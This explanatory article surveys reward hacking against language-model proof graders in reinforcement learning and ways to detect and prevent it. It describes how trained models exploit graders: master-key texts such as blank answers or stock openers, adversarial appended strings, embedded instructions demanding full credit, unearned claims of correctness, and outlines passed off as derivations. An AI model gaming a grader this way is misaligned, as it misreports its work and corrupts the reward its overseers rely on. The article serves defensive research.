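# Hardening language-model graders of mathematical proofs against exploitation in reinforcement learning

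## What is a language-model proof grader, and why does training put pressure on it?

A language-model proof grader is a large language model that reads a mathematical problem together with a written proof and returns a verdict or a mark. Teachers and competition juries have long done this work by hand. Research groups now give it to models, largely in order to train other models to write proofs. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic check gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure then makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. When the task is to write a proof, the grader's mark is the reward. The model in training is the prover, and an attempt is one proof that it writes for a given problem. (Research papers often say "verifier" or "judge" for the grader and "rollout" for the attempt.)

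*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a typical grader. It receives the problem, the proof and general marking instructions, and writes an analysis of the faults it finds. It then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or omissions, or 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. Other graders only pass or fail a proof, or use the 0 to 7 scale of the mathematical olympiads.

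### Why a final answer is not enough

When a problem has a numerical answer, a short program can compare the model's last line with an answer key, so no language-model grader is needed. Reinforcement learning on that signal raised models' scores on several school competitions from poor to near-perfect within about a year. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why the method does not carry over to proofs in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*.

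Many proof problems have no final answer to check. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad fixes positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd n, the digits of n^k written in base 2n are all greater than d. The problem states the conclusion, so only the argument can be graded. Other problems do have a final answer, but getting it right is weak evidence of sound reasoning. A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a is the same for all large n. The only such pair is a = b = 1, which a solver can guess after trying small cases. The hard part is ruling out every other pair, and a reward based only on the answer would give a guess the same score as a proof. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative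 Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, list circular arguments, pattern-matching on small cases, extra assumptions and invented theorems among the common faults behind models' correct answers.

Human experts could mark the proofs instead, and *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still describes expert inspection as the main method of checking. But it is far too slow for training. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that labelling about 20,000 proofs by hand would take at least 1,200 hours, or about three and a half minutes each. One published training run produced 1,024 new proofs per batch, which would take people about 60 hours to mark at that pace.

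### Informal and formal proof

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle provide another kind of automatic check. They verify proofs written in a formal language, in which the author must spell out every inference. Informal proofs, the kind found in textbooks and journals, leave many steps for the reader to fill in. For example, a reference solution to another 2025 olympiad problem opens by assuming "without loss of generality" that one quantity equals another plus one, and a trained reader supplies the missing reduction. Lean would not accept this step without a proof of the reduction, but a proof that Lean accepts does establish its formal statement.

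Many teams nevertheless grade informal proofs with a fallible model. One reason, according to Ma and colleagues, is that people mostly teach and publish mathematics in ordinary language, and automatic translation into a formal language was brittle in 2025, though it has since improved. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, also stress that Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. They cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements and statements that nobody could prove. Formal provers also have no clear lead in results. Shao and colleagues report that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO, as did their own model, which writes proofs in ordinary language. A team that wants readable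 proofs therefore has a reason to train on them directly, but it gives up the certainty of the formal check.

### One training step

Most of these projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close variant. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a small prover of four billion parameters without Lean or any other tool. In each cycle, the prover writes 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. A second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, reads each attempt and marks it from 0 to 7. The training program turns the marks into advantages, adjusts the prover, and repeats the cycle with new attempts.

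The advantage decides which attempts become more likely. In its simplest form it is a subtraction within the group of attempts at one problem:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the mean reward of the group

A positive advantage raises the probability of the text in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. When the whole proof gets a single mark, every word gets the same advantage, including the words of a false step. If all attempts at a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prover learns nothing from it. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued for dropping this division because it gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail.

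Suppose the prover makes 16 attempts at one problem, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The grader accepts two correct attempts and one flawed attempt, perhaps one that relies on an invented lemma. It rejects the other 13, which are all flawed. The mean reward is 3/16, or 0.1875.

| Attempts | Proof | Verdict | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under a faultless grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
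| 2 | correct | accepted | 1 | +0.8125 | +0.875 |
| 1 | flawed | accepted | 1 | +0.8125 | −0.125 |
| 13 | flawed | rejected | 0 | −0.1875 | −0.125 |

Training reinforces the flawed proof as much as each correct one. The formula uses only the grader's output, not the proof's actual validity, so the proof with the invented lemma gets a third of the upward push in this group. Dividing by the standard deviation does not help. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k))/G when k of G attempts are accepted. Here it is about 0.39, so every accepted proof, including the flawed one, gets an advantage of +2.08, and every rejected one gets −0.48.

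Wrongly accepted proofs do more harm on hard problems. If none of the 16 attempts is correct and the grader wrongly passes one, the mean reward is 1/16, so that attempt gets an advantage of 1 − 1/16 = +0.9375, and training reinforces only the invalid proof. Qu and colleagues removed problems that their starting model never solved, which should make such groups rarer. But they measured difficulty with the same grader that later supplied the reward, so a problem could have passed the filter because the grader accepted an invalid proof.

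### False accepts, false rejects and exploitation

The flawed proof in the table is a false accept, which is a flawed proof that the grader passes. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automatic marking at university level, one abstract algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. Human markers gave the submissions zero for failing to notice that the statement was false, while the language models gave credit for invented mathematics that reached the requested conclusion.

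A false reject is the opposite error, a correct proof that the grader fails. The same study has a mild version of it. An algorithms problem asked for an "if and only if" proof about minimum spanning trees although one of the two directions is false. Some solvers said so and gave a counterexample, which was the right response, and lost marks for it: DeepSeek-V3 awarded 0.75 out of 1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro awarded 0.9. In the example of 16 attempts, a grader that failed one of the two correct proofs would give it a negative advantage, and training would make that proof less likely. (How the rates of the two errors affect learning is a separate matter from how each arises.)

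Exploitation is a gain in reward that comes from the grader's errors and not from better proofs. Repetition can produce it without any intention to cheat. Suppose, as a simplification, that the same kinds of attempt keep recurring and that the share of each kind grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage. Correct proofs and flawed proofs that the grader accepts then grow at the same rate, keeping their two-to-one ratio, until together they fill the whole group. Mean reward rises from 0.1875 to 1, while the true success rate rises from 0.125 to about 0.67. The prover has improved, but a third of the gain in reward is exploitation, and the reward curve alone does not distinguish it from the improvement.

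That ratio may not hold in real training. A valid proof has to fit its problem, but a habit such as citing a convenient, nonexistent lemma may work on many problems in the same batch and receive a positive advantage on each. The prover can learn much more from a grader error tied to a recognizable feature of the text than from one made at random. Gupta and Joshi's survey centers on this distinction. They add that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including anything it accepts by mistake.

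A toy task in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how many wrong answers a check can accept even when it never rejects a correct one. The model must produce a string of twelve digits, each a 1 or a 2, by applying a rule to its input. All twelve must be right, but the automatic check covers only the last two, so it accepts 1,024 of the 4,096 possible strings. Only one of those is correct, and the other 1,023 also earn the full reward.

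Yang and colleagues saw a related loop in a real system, though the model they were training was itself a grader, rewarded only for reaching the right verdict. It sometimes produced malformed reasoning, with repeated phrases and self-interruptions, that happened to end in a correct verdict. This earned the reward, and the malformed reasoning became more frequent. In the failed runs they inspected, severe degradation often followed within roughly five to ten training steps.

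### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

People usually choose a grader by running it on a fixed set of proofs that experts have already marked and counting how often it agrees with them. During training, however, the prover writes the proofs, and its output shifts towards whatever the grader accepts. A weakness that affects one test proof in a thousand hardly changes the agreement score, but it can come to affect a large share of the prover's attempts once training rewards proofs that exploit it.

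A grader can also score well on a test by using features unrelated to whether a proof is valid. Mahdavi and colleagues deliberately wrote a grader that ignores the argument. It fails any problem containing the word "triangle", passes other entries that contain three dashes in a row, and fails the rest. It agreed with human markers on 65 percent of a standard test set, ahead of GPT-4.1, because language models often got geometry wrong and the models that produced the most correct proofs tended to separate sections with dashes. A small classifier that could not follow an argument reached 75 percent. If the first grader were used as a reward, a prover would presumably learn to add dashes.

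No serious team would train on that rule, but strong graders have a version of the same problem. Mahdavi and colleagues note that leading models exceeded 90 percent accuracy on one expert-marked benchmark. They then gave GPT-5 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two very hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained a critical error, and GPT-5 passed seven. That is about 85 percent accuracy, but every proof it accepted was wrong. If it made independent errors at the same rate on a group of 16 flawed attempts, it would have about a 92 percent chance of accepting at least one. The sample is small and no model was in training, so this figure is only an illustration. But it shows that a high accuracy score means little when correct proofs are rare, as they are on the hardest training problems.

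A prover's errors also become harder to catch as it improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one model, Qwen2.5-72B, check mathematical solutions from generators of different strength. It rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions from a weak generator but only 17 percent of those from a strong one. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while a strong model carries an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument. The study used problems with final answers and compared different models rather than successive stages of one training run. Gupta and Joshi observe that nobody has yet directly measured how far fixed tests understate a grader's exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO, warned that an old reward model might no longer suffice once the prover had changed,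 and reported experiments with retraining it during the run. Shao and colleagues also updated their proof grader as their prover improved.

Besides retraining, designers can harden the grader itself. They can add a known correct proof or a marking scheme to the grader's input, and choose between pass/fail scoring and partial credit. They can run several judges and choose a rule for combining the verdicts. Instead of having the grader judge the proof as a whole, they can have it check single steps or hand some claims to outside tools. They can test it on proofs with planted errors before and during training, and decide how many correct proofs they are willing to reject to keep a flawed one out.

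## How can one tell whether a rising reward means better answers?

The reward curve alone cannot distinguish better answers from exploitation, so researchers need a second measurement that plays no part in training. Where there is no answer key, they use a reference grader, which is a stronger language model or a panel of several. They save the model at regular intervals, have each saved version answer a fixed set of questions, and give the answers to both the training grader and the reference grader.

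If the training grader's score and the reference score rise together, the answers are probably getting better. If the training grader's score keeps rising while the reference score levels off or falls, the model is probably learning to satisfy the training grader. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this divergence in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as training grader and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as reference, and compared the two scores every 20 steps on a separate benchmark. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2 percent. After that, the training grader's score kept rising, to 72 percent, while the reference score began to fall and was below its peak at step 600.

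The change in the gap between the two graders' scores matters more than its size, which means little because one grader may be stricter than the other. A reference grader that always marks five points too low shifts its curve down by five points, but it cannot turn a rise into a fall. If its errors grow as the model's style changes, however, it could show a fall where there should be a rise, and the comparison alone does not rule this out. The researchers therefore also looked at the outputs, which had become more uniform and template-like.

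Training would still need a check if the stronger grader supplied the reward from the start, because training pushes the model to exploit any grader that supplies the reward. The stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on runs where they knew the grader's fault in advance, because they had put it there. They took a judge's ordinary score and added a bonus whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise:

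training reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Here the reward exceeds the ordinary score by exactly the bonus, so a growing gap can only mean that the model is collecting more of the bonus. The model learned to do this in six of the eight settings. In one of them, it scored 42.8 on a medical benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Exploitation began as early as step 68 in one setting and as late as step 478 in another, so a short trial run can end before it appears.

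### Accuracy before training and exploitation during it

An older study, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; first released in May 2025 as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*), shows why the comparison has to continue throughout training. It used math problems with a known final answer. The usual answer-checking program, which follows handwritten rules, almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14 percent of correct ones, such as 45° where the key had π/4. The researchers therefore had a small language model review whatever the program rejected. With an off-the-shelf reviewer, the model trained on the resulting rewards averaged 57.3 across several benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when the program alone set the rewards.

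They then fine-tuned the small grader on examples of good verdicts, which made it more accurate on a fixed test: the share of correct answers that it accepted rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 0.68 to 0.73. However, it failed when used in training. The researchers used GPT-4o as the reference grader, on 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned grader rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply, because the model being trained had begun to submit text with no content instead of answers. The trained model's best version averaged only 55.6. With the original, less accurate grader, the reward and GPT-4o's marks did not diverge in this way.

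A more accurate grader is not necessarily easier to exploit. xVerify-3B was more accurate than the other two graders on the same test, and the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for the whole run. Huang and colleagues attribute this to xVerify-3B giving a verdict directly, without first writing out reasoning that a misleading answer could influence.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, returned to the fine-tuned grader and its original version, this time training identical starting models against each. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned grader in three runs out of three and the original in one out of three, although the fine-tuned grader was again the more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933). Their explanation is a product that they call exposure:

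exposure of a faulty pattern = how often the starting model writes it × how often the grader accepts it

Twelve of the 36 main runs by Lyu and colleagues ended in exploitation, and in all twelve the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance. However, the researchers had first taught the model to produce these patterns occasionally, because it almost never did so unprompted. The runs therefore show which fault a model exploits first, but give little evidence of how often exploitation would arise naturally. The researchers could also count false accepts with an answer key, which a team training a prover cannot do.

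### The reference panel and the exploitation rate

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also studies training without an answer key. Its runs use medical and scientific questions, not proofs, but the reward resembles that of a proof grader with a marking scheme. Each question has a list of weighted criteria, the grader decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

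They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times with identical settings, twice in each subject, once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked answers to 300 test questions per subject at checkpoints 25 steps apart. The panel credited a criterion only when all three judges did.

To separate exploitation from improvement, the researchers looked at newly credited criteria, which are those the training grader accepted at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. They counted the new credit as incorrect if all three panel judges rejected it.

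exploitation rate = weight of the incorrect new credits ÷ weight of all new credits

Suppose the training grader newly credits five criteria with weights 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. All three judges reject the first and the last, and two of the three reject one of the others. The rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40 percent. The criterion rejected by only two judges does not count as incorrect, which makes the measure conservative.

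| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise when real improvements run out, and it has to be read alongside the panel's score. In the medical run against the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher panel scores against the same weak grader, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same 25 points.

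Results on an outside test agreed with the panel's. The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, mark answers to 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214. The run against the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had dropped to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, though its scores put the loss closer to a fifth. The run against the strong grader improved until step 350, reaching 0.319, and then stayed near that level. Each configuration had only one training run, so the turning points could shift on a repeat.

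Marking every criterion with three large models is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no panel, the self-internalization gap. They put the marking scheme into the model's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how much the probability of those answers fell when they removed the scheme. The fall shrinks as the model learns to write the answers it would have written with the criteria, without seeing them. This signal followed the panel's score closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training grader's reward, by contrast, was not a useful guide to when to stop the weak-grader runs.

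### Misapplied criteria and missing criteria

A model can gain marks without improving when the grader misapplies a criterion. The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits, which the researchers sorted with the help of language models. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 percent, the grader credited something the answer did not state, often by inferring it from context. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A proof grader may make the second kind of error by filling in a missing step itself and giving the author credit for it.

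A better grader should make fewer such errors, but it cannot make up for criteria that leave out something important. To check for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel judges compare answers from the medical model trained against the strong grader with answers from the untrained base model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they were given the marking criteria, but preferred the base model on 78.4 percent when they were not.

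The ratings they gave without the criteria suggest why. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800, and they contained more false claims. About 90 percent of the weight in the marking schemes rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent went to avoiding errors and other faults. Adding material could therefore gain many points and lose few. This explanation rests on correlations, since nobody retrained the model with rebalanced criteria. The prompt for the judges without the marking schemes also asked them to rate conciseness and count false claims, which may have strengthened their preference for the shorter answers.

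Still, the result limits what the HealthBench check can establish. HealthBench is a set of criteria, so it can expose a grader that misapplies its marking scheme but miss a fault that neither the scheme nor HealthBench penalizes. On HealthBench's questions, judges without criteria again rated the base model higher overall, though only by 4.64 to 4.41. A panel that marks proofs with the same scheme as the training grader would have the same limitation. If the scheme gave points for named steps and deducted nothing for false ones, both the panel and the training grader could reward a proof padded with false statements. At least some of the reference judges should therefore mark without the scheme.

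### Errors that the panel shares

The models on a reference panel also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 pass/fail decisions in each subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight and reaches 100 for a perfect match. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training grader scored just over 80 in both subjects, and the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5. Because the panel was no closer to the experts than the strong grader it was checking, some of the 15 to 28 percent of new credits it rejected in the strong grader's runs may have been correct. The evidence that the weak grader was exploited is stronger, because the rejection rate rose steadily and the HealthBench scores also fell.

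Errors that the panel shares with the training grader are more dangerous, because they leave no gap between the two. If every judge accepts the same invalid argument, it counts as an improvement when the exploitation rate is calculated. Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time, though independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family or the prompt did not eliminate shared errors. Neither study tested judges on proofs.

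For this reason a sample marked by experts remains the anchor. It need not be large, because its job is to measure the grader's error rates, which then correct the grader's marks on everything else. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula from medical testing:

true success rate = (pass rate + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

Here a is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and r is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a grader with a = 0.9 and r = 0.7 passes 30 percent of a model's proofs, the formula gives a true success rate of zero, since false accepts alone would produce that many passes. Lee and colleagues estimate that in this case about 200 expert-marked examples would give an interval for the true rate narrower than 0.1.

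Now suppose that the pass rate rises to 50 percent during training. If the grader's error rates have not changed, the true success rate has risen from zero to one third. But if the model has learned to write flawed proofs that the grader catches only half the time, r has dropped to 0.5 and the true success rate is still zero. Experts therefore have to mark proofs from both the starting model and the trained one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that error rates do differ this much between models. On biology questions, the quantity a + r − 1 for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying a single set of error rates to both models could even make the better model confidently appear to be the worse one.

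*ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level combinatorics, includes a small expert check of this kind on proofs. Its human auditors reviewed 50 automatic marks and accepted 45. If the sample was random, the true acceptance rate could lie anywhere between about 79 and 96 percent. That may be good enough for ranking models on a benchmark, but it applies only to proofs like those in the sample. (The expert audits of trained provers belong with the published training runs.)

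## What kinds of text earn marks without a proof, and how are they shut out?

Some text earns marks without containing any mathematics. A master key is a short, contentless text, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, that makes a grader return a positive verdict. An embedded instruction is a passage in the answer that tells the grader how to mark the answer. A self-verdict is the prover's own statement that its work is complete and correct. Most of the evidence comes from graders that compare a final answer with an answer key or mark a science answer against a list of criteria, so only part of it applies to proofs.

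### Master keys

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found master keys when one of their training runs collapsed. Their grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether a response to a question agreed with a reference answer. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model being trained had stopped solving the problems and wrote only a phrase that would normally introduce a solution, and the grader kept accepting these responses.

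They then tried ten master keys on a range of graders. Four were a blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were stock openers in four languages. They submitted each key as the entire response to every question in five test sets, so every acceptance was a false accept. The table gives the average false-accept rate over the ten keys on three mathematical test sets, and the highest rate any single key reached on any of the five sets.

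| Grader | Grade-school problems | High-school problems | AIME competition | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |

GPT-4o accepted a blank answer on 35.9 percent of the grade-school problems and a single punctuation mark on up to 24.4 percent. The paper's text gives 35 percent for punctuation, but that figure evidently includes blank answers. GPT-4o did worst on the easiest problems and Claude 4 Sonnet on the hardest, so a grader that passes this test on one set of problems may still fail it on another.

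Newer graders can do better. In November 2026 Lyu and colleagues measured how often seven graders accepted 14 contentless patterns on 471 problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14. A small specialized grader, xVerify-0.5B, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 percent of problems. But even one accepted pattern lets the model in training earn marks without a proof if it ever writes that pattern.

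In the same study, exploitation was more common on hard problems. A model that already sometimes wrote the patterns exploited the grader in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones. An accepted master key got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems, because few other attempts in its group passed. Olympiad proof problems are hard in this sense for most provers, so training would strongly reinforce an accepted empty text.

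### Why a capable grader accepts an empty answer

A likely cause is that the grader solves the problem itself, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and accepts the response even though the response never gave that answer. Zhao and colleagues treat the mechanism as unsettled, but one of their experiments fits this explanation well. When they removed the question from the grader's input, leaving only the reference answer and the response, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-accept rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on the grade-school problems and from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on the high-school ones. On a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, so something else must also cause false accepts there.

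Model size had an uneven effect. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest master keys, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with human ones. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the grader reason in writing and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably lower the rate. It cut the 72-billion-parameter model's overall rate from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent, possibly because written reasoning let the smaller model solve the problem.

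Removing the question is not an option for a proof grader, which has to know what the proof is supposed to establish.

### What carries over to whole proofs

A grader that has to check an argument step by step should detect that there is none, so the high rates for empty answers probably overstate the danger for proofs. A test closer to proof grading adds the contentless text to a real but wrong solution. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) did this with strings found by automatic search. The search builds short texts from words to which the grader assigns high probability at that point, and keeps those that change the grader's "no" to a "yes". Because the texts are made of likely words, a model in training could plausibly write them too.

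In 22 of 24 combinations of grader and test set, at least one string from the collection fooled the grader on more than 90 percent of problems when it replaced the whole response. When the researchers instead appended the strings to a wrong solution, the average success rate was 58.1 percent on Omni-Judge, a specialized mathematics grader, and 27.5 percent on Llama-3.2-3B. It was at most 23 percent on the Qwen and Gemma models and zero on two other specialized graders. Part of the drop reflects how success was counted, since the first result required only one string to work and the second averaged over all of them. But most graders also seem more likely to reject a response when they can see a wrong solution in it.

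The tendency to supply what a text lacks does carry over. Of the incorrect credits that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted, about a third were for things the answer had not stated. Ospanov and colleagues give the example of an olympiad proof that a human marked 1 out of 7. GPT-5 mini graded it 16 times with a marking scheme and 16 times without. Without the scheme, it gave 2.94 on average and objected that the proof asserted a central inequality without deriving it. With the scheme, it gave 7 every time and called the same step clear and valid. The proof contained real mathematics, so it was not a master key, but the grader again rewarded text for resembling what was expected.

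### Instructions to the grader and self-verdicts

Instructions to the grader embedded in answers are a known problem in schools. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) added such instructions to real student answers and raised the mark in an average of 56.9 percent of cases across five language-model graders.

Self-verdicts are the better documented problem in training. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a second model checking each response against a list of criteria. Early in the project, the trained model began adding remarks that its responses met every requirement. In one example, it was asked to write five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. It followed nearly every joke with a note on the requirements that joke met, then vouched for the whole set.

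In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a large teacher model was given the weighted marking criteria for each science question and wrote answers meant to score as high as possible. A smaller model first learned to imitate these answers and then went through reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of the smaller model's responses for mentioning the criteria or asserting their own correctness. On a task that required deriving a probability distribution in physics, its response described a derivation without giving one, claimed to be at least 7,000 words long, and received full marks. Another model's response to the same task gave actual formulas and received 0.648 out of 1.

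When the same grader marked the flagged responses again under stricter rules, the average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so more than half of the original reward was undeserved.

The false credit also removed much of the training signal. In 41.2 percent of the groups, all eight attempts had full marks, so an attempt with a real derivation gained nothing over one that merely claimed to have it. (Penalties for length could still separate them.)

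The habit seems to have started in the imitation stage. In a comparison run, the smaller model wrote its own text during that stage, and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next word. After the same reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged 1.7 percent of its responses, and stricter marking lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The teacher's high-scoring answers may have contained some self-praise, which the smaller model learned to imitate and reinforcement learning then made more frequent.

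Removing the teacher's instruction to maximize the score did not solve the problem, because the trained model then turned to outlines that list what an answer should explain without explaining it. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6 percent of its responses as outlines, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The share is approximate because the rule can also flag legitimate advice. A proof could fail in the same way if it listed steps, such as showing that a sequence is bounded and then applying a compactness theorem, without carrying them out.

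Correct proofs often call some steps clear and end by saying that the proof is complete. A grader that penalized every such sentence would reject some correct proofs, so it has to give these sentences no weight and look for the argument.

### Cleaning the grader's input

The simplest defence is a program that inspects the response before the grader reads it. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used one in the proof stage of training their olympiad model SU-01, where the grader was DeepSeekMath-V2. The program looks for three faults:

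- leaked template markers, which are the special codes that normally separate the speakers in a conversation with a model
- unbalanced markers around the model's private reasoning
- severe repetition

If it finds any of them, it replaces the response with a safe fallback answer, which the grader marks instead. This stops the prover from earning a reward by confusing the software that assembles the grader's input, but it also means that a correct proof with a formatting fault fails.

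Cleaning can remove only what a program can recognize, and how much it helps depends on what fools the grader. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu discarded every string that contained a special symbol, a speaker marker, a verdict word or a reference to the answer. The false-accept rate fell from 30.4 to 1.4 percent on Omni-Judge, but only from 98.3 to 94.5 percent on Qwen3-30B, which also accepted ordinary words. A filter like SU-01's would also let through a well-formed sentence of self-praise.

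### Hiding the reasoning and marking off the proof

Reasoning models usually think at length before they write the proof, and this text can contain claims of success. The grading program can remove it and pass on only the proof. It typically finds the reasoning by the markers around it, which is one reason to reject responses with unmatched markers. The program can also remove any separate self-assessment after the proof. But this leaves the model's verdicts on its own work inside the proof. In the jokes example, these appeared between the items, so cutting the last paragraph would have missed them. Deleting sentences by keyword to remove such verdicts would damage genuine proofs.

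The program can also place the proof between fixed delimiters and tell the grader beforehand to treat everything between them as material to assess, not as instructions. The stricter grading prompt in *OPD Before RL* does this for the entire conversation. The study of student answers by Li, Filippov and colleagues suggests that the order matters. In a small case study with Qwen3-4B, a boundary set before the answer roughly halved the grader's attention to an embedded instruction, while warnings placed after the answer cut it by about a third. Even with defensive instructions in place, embedded instructions raised the mark in more than 30 percent of cases for most graders. Delimiters also do nothing against master keys and self-verdicts, which contain no instructions.

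### Making self-verdicts costly

He and colleagues countered self-praise by adding two criteria to every task. One asked whether the response was clean, without artifacts such as long self-evaluation, and the other asked whether it was complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that self-praise and overlong responses returned when they removed the criteria. They support this with example responses rather than a count.

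It probably helped that their model earned a reward of 1 if it met all criteria and 0 otherwise, because a single remark of self-praise could reduce the reward to 0. If a task instead had ten criteria of equal weight and the reward were the share met, self-praise would lower the reward by only 0.1. It would still raise the total whenever it won credit for two criteria that the response would otherwise fail. A proof grader on the 0 to 7 scale would need a comparable rule, such as a cap on the mark when a response substitutes claims for steps.

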